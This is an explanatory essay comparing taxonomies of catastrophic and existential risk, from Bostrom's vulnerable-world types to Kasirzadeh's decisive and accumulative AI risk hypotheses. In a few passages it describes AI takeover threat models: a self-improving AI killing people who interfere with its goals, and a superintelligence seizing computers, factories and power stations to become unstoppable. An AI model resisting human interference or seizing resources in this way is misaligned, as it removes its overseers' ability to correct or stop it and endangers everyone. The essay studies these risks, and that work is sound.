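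Type-2 therefore includes both risks from destructive power and risks from side-effects. A government tempted to strike first (Type-2a) could devastate civilization by itself, whereas a driver (Type-2b) could not. Bostrom groups them together because most people in either position would be tempted to take the damaging action. He points out that a handful of nuclear powers would not be so alarming if only one in a million actors in their position would strike first. With ten such states, the chance of any first strike would be about one in 100,000. The danger is serious when fear of the other side gives almost any government a reason to strike.

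Three of the four types follow from two questions: how many actors the disaster takes, and how unusual their motives must be.

| | Ordinary motives are enough | It takes very unusual motives |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, or at most a few hundred, can cause the disaster | Type-2a | Type-1 |
| The disaster takes a great many actors | Type-2b | No type |

The typology needs no type for the last cell, because too few people would ever have such motives. If half of humanity had to act to cause a disaster and only one person in a million was willing, the number of willing people would be too small by a factor of 500,000.

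The table omits Type-0, the hidden danger, because the actors do not know that what they are doing is dangerous. Bostrom defines the other three types by what would happen in the semi-anarchic default condition, the present world of weak policing and weak global governance. He leaves that condition out of the definition of Type-0, which makes sense because people in a perfectly governed world could also switch on a collider without knowing it would be fatal.

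The types describe ways a civilization can be vulnerable, so one field of technology can appear in several of them. Nuclear physics provides examples of Type-1 (a bomb that is easy to make), Type-2a (a first strike) and arguably Type-0 (a test that ignites the atmosphere when nobody suspected it could). An ordinary accident is harder to classify. If a virus escapes from a laboratory whose staff knew the risk and took sensible precautions, the disaster has no obvious type, because the danger was not hidden, the staff did not want to destroy anything and they were not racing a rival.

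### Few people or many

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives accidents their own class. It starts from the observation that people tend to spread activities that help them and give up activities that hurt them. People might still pursue an activity that could kill everybody because they don't know about the harm, know about it and carry on, or want to cause it. The paper combines these three possibilities with the number of people it takes to produce the risk, which gives six classes. Disasters that start without human activity, such as an asteroid strike, go into a separate class of natural risks.

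| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen risk: a physics experiment starts an unsuspected reaction | Latent risk: people burn fossil fuels before anyone knows that this warms the climate |
| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk: an engineered virus escapes despite precautions | Commons risk: people go on burning fossil fuels once they know |
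| They intend the harm | Malicious risk: terrorists release an engineered virus | Conflict risk: a war between major powers escalates |

Knowledge and intention are separate, but three rows cover both because nobody can intend a harm without knowing that it is possible.

Unseen risks are most likely to come from unprecedented technology. A risk can count as unseen even if outsiders know about it, as long as the people doing the work are largely unaware of it. In an accident risk, the people doing the work know what could go wrong and roughly how, as when a technical fault starts a nuclear war. Malicious risks come from attackers who intend to do widespread damage, but not necessarily to kill everyone. A pandemic that ended humanity would be in this class even if the group that started it meant to kill only the inhabitants of one city.

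Latent risks usually do their damage indirectly or after a delay, since otherwise many people would soon notice. Asbestos is a small-scale example, because people used it widely before they realized it caused disease. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but fail to coordinate to prevent it. Conflict risks include wars and genocides. Most people who fight wars intend harm, but only as a means to something else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare conflict risks to commons risks because the two sides often fail to reach a settlement that would have left both better off.

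The clearest cases of destructive power are malicious risks, and the clearest cases of negative externalities are commons risks. These two classes differ in how many people cause the risk and in what those people intend. Most of the hard cases fall into the other four classes. For example, the strangelet is an unseen risk, and the escaped virus is an accident risk.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between few and many people at around 100,000 or one million, and accept that risks near it will have features of both classes. They think the exact figure rarely matters, because most plausible risks are far from it. A disaster might require the actions of only one person, a company or a military unit, or of the population of a major power or the whole world.

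The boundary concerns the number of people needed to cause the disaster, which can be far smaller than the number able to cause it. A virus escaping from a laboratory is a risk from few people, however many laboratories there are. But if each attacker could kill only 1,000 people, it would take 1.15 million attackers to reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. Their attacks would fall just across the boundary, among the conflict risks, even if none of the attackers knew of the others.

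A nuclear war can fall into either category, depending on how it starts. If a faulty warning system convinces a government that it is under missile attack and it fires its own missiles, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an accident. If a conventional proxy war escalates until one side deliberately uses nuclear weapons, they call it a conflict. A safe first strike is harder to classify. A president and a few advisers could order one in peacetime, but they would be acting on behalf of a whole country and using its armed forces. The strike looks malicious if we count only the people who decide, but like a conflict if we count everyone they act for. Bostrom avoids this problem by treating each state as one actor.

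A risk can also change class as people learn more about it, even if the technology stays the same. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discussed an AI system that rapidly improves itself and then kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They classed this risk as unseen to the extent that nobody knew of an algorithm that could behave this way. If a developer read their warning and built such a system anyway, the risk would be closer to an accident risk.

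The cause of a disaster mainly affects how it begins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk leads to extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists have a 10 per cent chance of starting a deadly outbreak, that such an outbreak has a 20 per cent chance of spreading worldwide, and that a worldwide pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. The probability of extinction is then 0.02 per cent. If the same virus escaped from a laboratory instead, c might be very different, but g and e would be about the same once the virus was spreading.

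The six classes therefore apply only to the first stage. Each risk also belongs to a class for how it grows and another for how it reaches the last survivors. The terrorists' virus is "cascading" in the second stage, because it grows through many small steps, and a "vector" risk in the third, because people carry it with them. In *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*, Aird gives his personal view that the whole scheme is probably the most useful of those he lists.

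### Climate change in the two schemes

People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realized this was changing the climate. During that time, climate change was what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a latent risk. It has since become more of a commons risk, because people know about the damage but have not managed to work together to stop it. It may still be partly latent. If the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect, further emissions could trigger a catastrophic shift that emitters do not foresee.

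Bostrom classifies devastating climate change as a Type-2b vulnerability, and his definition of that type does not mention what the people causing the damage know. His test for Type-0, however, suggests a different classification for the early period. Before anyone understood the danger, even a perfectly coordinated world would have burned coal, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. If that had devastated civilization, it would have fitted Type-0, although Bostrom illustrates the type only with dramatic experiments.

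Under both schemes, climate change can therefore change class when people discover the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would reclassify it because the people burning fuel now know that doing so is dangerous, whereas Bostrom would reclassify it because an agreement between those people could now prevent the harm.

The two schemes differ more over how bad the warming must be to count. Bostrom's example is an imagined climate much worse than the real one, so the warming that forecasters expect might not fit any of his types. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a path to extinction by how it would start, even if extinction is very unlikely, so calling climate change a commons risk doesn't imply anything about how likely it is to kill everyone.

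### Two simpler lists

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American appeals judge and law professor Richard Posner used only four classes: natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes and intentional catastrophes (table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's). According to Parson's 2007 review, *The Big One*, Posner concentrated on one leading risk from each class: asteroids, strangelets, global warming and bioterrorism. He quickly dismissed most others, either because he thought them too small to count (such as earthquakes and natural pandemics) or because he thought they would take decades of scientific progress to become real threats (such as superintelligent machines).

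The word "other" in Posner's third heading shows that he regarded scientific accidents as unintended too, but he still puts strangelets and global warming in separate classes. Parson describes the class that includes global warming as the unintended consequences of productive activity, and Joseph St. Cyr's 2006 review in the *Natural Resources Journal* adds ozone loss and deforestation as examples. All of these involve the ordinary activities of large numbers of people, whereas one laboratory could make a strangelet.

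Posner's classes are close to a simpler version of the six-part grid. Unseen and accident risks fall under scientific accidents, latent and commons risks fall under other unintended catastrophes, and the intentional class covers both terrorists and armies. The list is easier to use than the grid, but it doesn't show whether people need to discover a danger or only act on what they already know.

Posner hoped to analyse all four classes of risk with one method, cost-benefit analysis. Parson is persuaded that each risk deserves more attention, but says that Posner argues for each one separately. The evidence varies greatly between classes. Astronomers can count large asteroids and study the marks of past impacts. For strangelets, a team at Brookhaven produced upper limits on the risk that ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion a year, depending on its assumptions. When Parson wrote,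 no risk assessment had estimated the probability of the most extreme changes in climate.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) sorts risks into three classes: natural dangers, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts; accidental by-products of industrial civilization, chiefly climate change and biodiversity loss; and the misuse and abuse of "dual-use" technology, which can do good or harm. Centrifuges, for example, can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The last two classes closely match negative externalities and destructive power.

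Torres puts particle collider accidents in the same class as climate change and the possibility that radio messages into space might attract hostile aliens. A few people could cause a collider accident or attract aliens, so the class cannot be defined by the number of people involved, but the harm in all three cases is a by-product. Posner instead puts collider accidents and climate change in separate classes.

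This list is less consistent about mistakes. Torres writes that people could cause a catastrophe with dual-use technology through "error or terror", so a virus that escapes from a laboratory seems to belong with the terrorist's virus. A collider accident would also be an error by a few scientists, yet it belongs with climate change, probably because a virus has an obvious use as a weapon and a collider does not. If so, the class of an accident depends on what else people could have done with the technology, even if nobody considered it.

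The table compares the four lists. Where an author does not discuss a case, the entry follows from the definition of the class.

| Danger | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Posner | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a virus | Type-1, if this is easy enough | Malicious | Intentional | Misuse |
| A virus escapes from a laboratory | No obvious type | Accident | Scientific accident | Misuse, through error |
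| A collider makes a strangelet | Type-0 | Unseen | Scientific accident | By-product |
| People burn fossil fuels | Type-2b, if the result is devastating | Latent or commons | Other unintended | By-product |
| Two states fight a nuclear war | Type-2a | Conflict or accident | Intentional | Misuse |
| An asteroid hits the Earth | None | Natural | Natural | Natural |

One disaster can also have causes in two classes. Torres calls climate change and biodiversity loss "context risks", because their most important effect may be to make almost every other danger worse. They could aggravate old disputes and start new ones, which would make war and terrorism more likely. If two countries fought a nuclear war over water that climate change had made scarce, firing the missiles would be a misuse of technology, and the water shortage would be a by-product of industry.

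### Whether nature is a cause

Korhonen writes in *On extinction risk, commons risk, and "natural" disasters* that he used to sort catastrophes into "consumption risks" and "unilateralist's risks", names that suggest much the same contrast as that between side-effects and destructive power. He now prefers the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, especially "commons risk", which he thinks describes sustainability problems well, but he objects to their separate class for natural risks.

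Korhonen argues that natural hazards become disasters because people are vulnerable to them. Poor people are usually the most vulnerable, because they often cannot afford solid houses or land in safer places. Much of the harm from an earthquake or a flood therefore has social and economic causes. Korhonen cites researchers who want to drop the phrase "natural disaster", and reports that the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction officially phased it out in 2018. He adds that pollution does the most harm to people who are already poor or marginalized.

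This objection is strongest for disasters that leave most people alive. A solid house would do little to protect people from an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which Parson says would kill most or all of humanity. Such impacts happen once every 50 to 100 million years. Even then, people might have failed to look for the asteroid or develop a way to deflect it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly accept the point, writing that any account of a natural catastrophe must explain why human efforts to prevent it failed. They also expect that when people do too little to prevent a risk, the reason is probably a tragedy of the commons. An asteroid strike that governments could have prevented, but that each left to the others, would then have a natural origin but also result from a failure to cooperate.

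### Structure as a cause

A technology can also help cause a disaster by changing the situation in which people make decisions. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Their interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a much larger war. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of cause structural.

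Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have made much difference. Misuse might not have happened if somebody had stopped the attacker, and an accident might not have happened if an engineer had been more careful. A structural risk would have been about the same whatever any one person did. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide. The test fits climate change well, because one driver makes no measurable difference. It fits a first strike less well, because a government that would never strike first also gives its rival less to fear. But if that government's leader lost office, a successor would face the same incentive to strike.

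In AI policy, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structure as a third class to a debate that had mostly sorted risks into misuse and accidents. They warn that AI might help a state to find its enemies' submarines, which would make nuclear war more likely even if every AI system worked perfectly. They also show that a single event can belong to more than one class. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed somebody after engineers had switched off its emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The death looked like a failure of the vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a later catalogue, includes a class of "negative externality" harms from AI, such as environmental damage from its energy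 use and the exploitation of workers who make its hardware. The opposite class, "direct harm", is much broader than destructive power, since it includes discrimination and loss of privacy as well as cyberattacks. These classes sort harms by whether they come directly from what an AI system produces or does. The catalogue sorts causes separately, by intention and by whether a human or an AI triggers the harm, among other things. Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that no way of organizing such a list is obviously best and that completeness matters more.

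### Different causes, same damage

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, start instead from what a disaster would damage. Rees, who has often contrasted humanity's footprint with the power of small groups, is one of the six authors. The paper describes a catastrophe by the critical system that breaks down, the way the threat spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit the damage. For example, if nobody managed to deflect an asteroid, its impact might spread dust through the atmosphere and block the sunlight that crops need.

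The critical systems range from the body's cells and organs to ecosystems and the food supply. Some threats spread on the wind or in the sea. Others copy themselves, as viruses and computer worms do, or travel through human networks such as air routes. Ideas, including instructions for making a pathogen at home, can spread this way too.

Avin and colleagues apply the first two parts of their scheme to eight scenarios, and some of those with the most similar effects have very different causes. An asteroid, an enormous volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky and cause mass starvation. A list sorted by cause would put the war far from the other two, yet ways of producing food with little sunlight would help after any of the three. Avin and colleagues still see reasons to work on deflecting asteroids and on nuclear disarmament, but they think food deserves more attention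 than it would get if researchers studied each danger by itself.

The third part of the scheme is again about causes. A pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring diseases in animals, or because a laboratory released a virus by mistake. For the laboratory, Avin and colleagues consider failures by individuals, such as a lack of skill, failures by institutions, such as bad incentives or too few staff, and weak enforcement at a higher level. A laboratory that ignores harm to the public would be an example of bad incentives. Negative externalities are therefore one of many reasons prevention might fail in this scheme, and they can contribute to almost any kind of disaster. Avin and colleagues left these failures out of their table of scenarios because each scenario would have split into many smaller ones.

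Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two schemes as complementary, but they give a good reason to track causes as well. A natural pandemic and an engineered one could damage the same systems and spread in the same way, yet require different prevention. Monitoring farm animals would not stop a terrorist from making a virus. Restricting access to dangerous information might prevent many malicious attacks, whichever system they targeted, but not the spread of a virus from a bat to a farmer.

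## Taxonomies that separate sudden from gradual catastrophe

Several researchers have sorted catastrophes by how quickly they happen. Their classes can look like those in lists sorted by cause, because destructive power often acts suddenly and side-effects often build up gradually. An engineered virus might kill most of its victims within a year, for example, while burning fuel warms the planet over many decades. But side-effects can also cause sudden disasters, and people can use weapons to ruin a society slowly.

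### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts existential risks into four classes. Two of their names, "bangs" and "whimpers", come from the description of the world's end in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". The classes depend partly on whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", by which Bostrom means a society whose members have used technology to gain much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives. The table gives an intended and an unintended example of each class, all from the paper.

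| Class | What happens | An intended example | An unintended example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | A terrorist releases an engineered virus | Greenhouse gases set off runaway warming |
| Crunch | People survive but can never reach posthumanity | A world government permanently stops technological progress | Survivors of a collapse cannot rebuild because earlier generations used up the best resources |
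| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that is a small part of what was possible and desirable | A repressive world government takes permanent control | A superintelligent AI pursues goals that its makers gave it by mistake |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value | Hostile aliens slowly conquer it | Colonists race to claim space and burn up its resources |

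Most weapon scenarios are what Bostrom calls bangs. He ranked them roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, imagining microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second and runaway warming last. He left out biodiversity loss and the build-up of air pollution because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

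Resource depletion is Bostrom's first example of a crunch. In his scenario, a cataclysm other than depletion destroys modern technology, and the survivors find that their ancestors have already taken the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. He adds that rebuilding could be easier if plenty of technical knowledge survived. Losing coal would also matter more than losing copper, because survivors could salvage copper from ruined cities but could not recover coal that people had burned.

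This crunch has a slow cause, centuries of mining, and could also have a very fast one, such as an afternoon of nuclear missile launches. A nuclear war would be a bang if it killed everyone, but part of a crunch if people survived and never rebuilt. Bostrom's classes therefore depend on how a disaster ends as well as how quickly it happens.

Bostrom's definitions include speed only for bangs and whimpers. A government could impose a crunch overnight or over a century. Even for bangs and whimpers, speed does not depend on whether the harm is deliberate or a side effect. Runaway warming is a bang, although billions of people would have caused it by burning fuel. Conquest by aliens would be a deliberate armed attack, but it is a whimper because Bostrom expects it to be slow, and he expects that only because humans would by then have spread across so much of space.

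In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) contrasted what individuals do to the people near them with what whole societies do through technology. He thought that the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still applied between neighbours, but that a "growing realm of collective action" now overshadowed these everyday dealings. In this realm, he wrote, doer, deed and effect are no longer what they were. His contrast has more to do with how many people it takes to cause a disaster than with how long the disaster takes, though the two are easy to confuse.

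### Why slow dangers may get less attention

Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. She suggests that many risks people call existential are sexy. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes sexy risks as "epistemically neat and technology-focused", and unsexy ones as gradual, coming from people's behaviour, and hard to study or explain. Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation, which she considers the most pervasive global catastrophic risk.

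In a 2019 conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann says that sexy risks get more money and air time. People neglect unsexy risks, play them down or treat them as some other kind of problem. She blames the complexity of these risks, their slow onset and several common biases. For example, if a river has slightly fewer fish each year, each generation may take the number it grew up with as normal. She thinks some unsexy risks may be more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones, and she questions whether existential risks are dramatically more pressing than other global catastrophes.

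People sometimes notice slow dangers, though it is plausible that they react more strongly to sudden ones. Climate change is gradual, complex and caused by ordinary behaviour, yet governments have been negotiating about it for decades. They have still done too little, but the incentives that lead herdsmen to overgraze a common pasture could explain that even if everyone understood the danger perfectly.

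Overpopulation is also an awkward example of a danger people tend to overlook, since it was the subject of both Ehrlich's bestseller and Hardin's famous essay in 1968. People may worry about it less today partly because the raw material shortages Ehrlich expected did not arrive, which would be a reasonable response to evidence rather than a bias.

Kuhlemann's argument is more convincing as a warning about how people choose what to study. A researcher can describe a terrorist's virus in a paragraph, and its victims would all die of the same disease. The effects of a growing population are spread across farming, migration, water and war, so a specialist in any one of them might see only a small part of the problem. But to show that sexy risks crowd out unsexy ones, she would also need evidence that money and attention would move to the unsexy risks if people stopped worrying about the sexy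 ones.

### How weaknesses build up

A slow danger might weaken a society for a long time before anything dramatic happens. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, reprint an argument they first published in 2018, that researchers pay too much attention to the dramatic event. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

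Liu and colleagues describe a hazard as "what kills us" and a vulnerability as "how we die". The hazard is the outside threat, such as an earthquake, and the vulnerability is a weakness in the society, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, which here means that the houses stand in an earthquake zone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new disease capable of destroying a staple crop has a 20 per cent chance of appearing this century, a 50 per cent chance of then reaching the main farming regions, and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing a famine that brings down civilization. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Halving any of the three numbers would halve that risk, so planting a wider variety of crops could help as much as preventing half of all new crop diseases.

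Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food and water. Others exist because nobody has acted, as when governments know how to build a defence against asteroids but have not built one. A third group, which includes the world's dependence on a few staple crops, comes from careless action. People create the fourth group on purpose. For example, the United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack because it thinks this helps to deter an enemy, even though the warning systems can be wrong.

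The main support for "boring apocalypses" comes from history. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which civilizations declined through slow, complicated processes, and in which small outside shocks could destabilize an already weak society. They also warn that a simple technical fix for one hazard could give governments an excuse to leave deeper weaknesses alone. A fix can also create new dangers. For example, AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictator find his opponents.

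However, a strong society would not protect against some hazards. If a physics experiment destroyed the Earth, vulnerability and exposure would both be total, and only preventing the experiment would help. Liu and colleagues accept this, but think such hazards are a small subset. Another weakness of the historical evidence is that the civilizations that collapsed were regional. Their neighbours survived, and other societies later grew up in the same places. The history is good evidence that a society can decline slowly, but much weaker evidence that all of humanity could decline and never recover.

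Liu and colleagues do not claim that vulnerability must grow, but Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that it might. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom worried that people might draw a single black ball from the urn of inventions, while Manheim suggests that enough white and gray balls could together bring civilization down. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

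He begins with a simple model of a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently, the system's chance of failure is calculated in the same way as the chance that at least one of many people attacks. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system with ten parts has an almost 10 per cent chance of failing that year, and a system with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. A traditional family farm needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from a neighbour. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and ordering software. If the servers fail, they may fail for every farm in the country at once, so neighbours may be unable to help.

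If each of the hundred parts has a backup that also has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the backups fail independently, the system's chance of failing drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if one in twenty failures of a part also disables its backup, the system's chance of failing is nearly 6 per cent. The fragility of a complex society therefore depends heavily on whether its backups share a weakness with the systems they back up.

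Manheim gives some evidence that they often do. Carmakers had used several suppliers of metallic paint to protect themselves, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all of those suppliers bought their pigments from one factory, which had shut down. A later study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. Computer processors from different companies have also had closely related security flaws, because the companies used the same technique to speed up their chips.

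Manheim also gives an economic reason to expect too few backups. A company, like the laboratory that might start a pandemic, can lose no more than it owns, but its failure may cost its customers, and their customers, far more. Manheim compares the resulting fragility to pollution, and in this respect his hypothesis describes a danger from negative externalities.

Moderate spending on safety could make the worst disasters worse. A town that loses power every month will keep candles and generators. If engineers reduce the failures to one every fifty years, people may throw the generators away and come to rely on electricity for heating, water and payments. The rare failure would then do much more damage than a monthly one did. Manheim argues that the same applies to technology in general, because systems that seldom fail can grow very complicated before anybody learns where they are weak.

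He states the assumptions his argument depends on. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, must keep becoming more efficient and less resilient. Resources must stay scarce enough that people are reluctant to pay for backups, and weaknesses must be hard to find in advance. For collapse to follow, people must be unable to go back to simpler technology, and failures must either spread between systems or have a common cause. Computer networks show that fragility is not inevitable, because their designers planned for parts to fail.

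Manheim's examples support the claim that many companies depend on the same few suppliers, but they fall far short of showing that collapse is certain. The shortage of car paint was a nuisance, and most customers could have bought a car in another colour. Some kinds of complexity also make a society safer. A village that grows all its own food can starve after one bad harvest, while a country with ships, ports and foreign suppliers can import grain. Manheim gives good reasons to look for hidden weaknesses, but it is unclear whether they are growing faster than people's ability to cope with them.

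### One decisive failure or many small ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Her "decisive hypothesis" concerns abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or permanent decline. In the usual scenario, developers create a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. It takes over computers, factories and power stations because these help with almost any goal, and each gain makes it harder to stop. In her "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

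She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI manages much of daily life. Several problems have been getting worse for years:

- Personalized propaganda and faked recordings have made it hard for people to know what to believe.
- Criminals have taken control of badly protected household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
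- Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who trust them less and censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable.

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Governments try to restore order, but years of false information have left the public divided and suspicious. Once-minor faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

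Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other, to explain how problems that people could manage separately might combine. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts. Feedback makes it larger, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. At some threshold, another small disturbance changes the whole system. The blackout in her scenario does more damage because the markets are already unstable, and the crash is harder to deal with because people no longer trust their governments.

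A decisive catastrophe starts with a single superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, while an accumulative one starts with many ordinary AI systems, each of which affects only some parts of society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because those economies started to recover while the virus was still circulating.

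Her scenario also makes the slow build-up look more important than it may be. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the disturbance in her story is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. To test her hypothesis, researchers would need to model how much worse the same attack would be when trust is low and markets are weak. She acknowledges that such models still need to be built and checked against historical data.

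In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) use her terms differently. They apply both terms to "systemic" risks, which come from the way many AI systems interact with society and can arise even if each system works as intended. Their small-scale example of a decisive failure is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated traders reacted to each other and the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in minutes before recovering. Their accumulative risks include mass unemployment and the gradual loss of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood.

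The flash crash was sudden, but no single machine caused it, so it would be hard to place in Kasirzadeh's scheme. In that scheme, a decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system and an accumulative one starts with many lesser systems. Grey and Segerie keep her distinction between fast and slow catastrophes but drop the one between single and multiple sources. They also mention a 2020 analysis which argued that permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, many accumulative disasters would be terrible but not existential.

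### Speed and cause vary independently

People may confuse the speed of a catastrophe with its cause because the best-known examples differ in both. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes nuclear war as a sudden danger in the hands of a few powerful actors, and climate change as a gradual one that comes from small effects of everyone's choices. A reader who knew only these two cases could easily conclude that the number of actors responsible determines how fast a catastrophe happens.

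The two often go together because small contributions usually take time to add up, and an attacker who strikes quickly gives the victims less chance to defend themselves. But each mechanism can also work at the other speed.

| | Sudden harm | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A state carries out a nuclear first strike | Repeated attacks wear a society down |
| Side-effects | Warming crosses a threshold and temperatures jump | Polluted air shortens people's lives a little every year |

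A side effect can do sudden harm when a sink or a stock has a threshold, as in the earlier examples of accumulating waste and overfishing. It can also do sudden harm without any build-up, as in the strangelet scenario, where physicists would have destroyed the Earth as a by-product of one experiment.

A series of smaller attacks could likewise do as much damage as a great war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks destroy 3 per cent of the world's economic capacity every year, while rebuilding and growth add back 2 per cent of what is left. The economy would then shrink by about 1 per cent a year and be half its original size after 65 years. If the decline continued for another decade, it would reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. Governments would probably fight back harder as the damage grew, but in the "easy nukes" scenario the police could not stop such attacks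 until the survivors had given up cities and electricity.

A single attack can also cause a gradual catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a "doomsday virus" that combines a high death rate with long latency, so infected people feel well for a long time. If the latency were five years, most of humanity might catch the virus before anybody died of it. Terrorists would have caused this catastrophe deliberately, but infections would build up unnoticed, much as pollutants can in an environmental sink.

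Whether a disaster counts as sudden also depends on which part of it we time. Kasirzadeh compares her accumulative hypothesis to rising emissions and to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, because each new weapon adds a little to the danger. The superpowers spent decades building their arsenals but could have fired many of the missiles within hours, and the resulting famine might have lasted years.

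## How large each kind of risk is thought to be

Most published estimates put the risk of extinction from destructive power above the risk from side effects. In the best-known list of estimates, almost all the difference comes from engineered pandemics, because its author thinks nuclear war is no more likely than climate change to ruin humanity's future.

### Ord's list

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses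 a further 1 in 1,000 for "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation, biodiversity loss and running out of critical resources. Ord's total for all causes was about 1 in 6.

On these figures, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carry a risk of about 3.4 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for climate change and other environmental damage. This makes destructive power look about 17 times as dangerous as side-effects. If engineered pandemics are left out, however, side-effects look twice as dangerous as destructive power, because nuclear war accounts for only about 0.1 per cent.

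The comparison also depends on how we classify laboratory accidents, since Ord was worried about both accidents and deliberate attacks. Suppose half of the risk he assigned to engineered pandemics came from accidents, and we counted accidents as by-product harm. Destructive power would then pose a risk of about 1.8 per cent, and by-products about 1.9 per cent.

AI is even harder to classify. A machine that killed people because they were in its way would have great destructive power, but the deaths might be a by-product of its makers' attempt to win a war or earn a profit. It is also unclear, according to the forum post, whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes people deliberately misusing obedient AI systems. That estimate is more than twice his figures for nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage combined, so the way AI is classified largely determines which kind of risk is judged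 greater.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear war has risen. For pandemics and AI, he judges that some changes have raised the risk and others have lowered it. He gives no new numbers. He had rounded most of his earlier estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and he thinks none has changed by that much.

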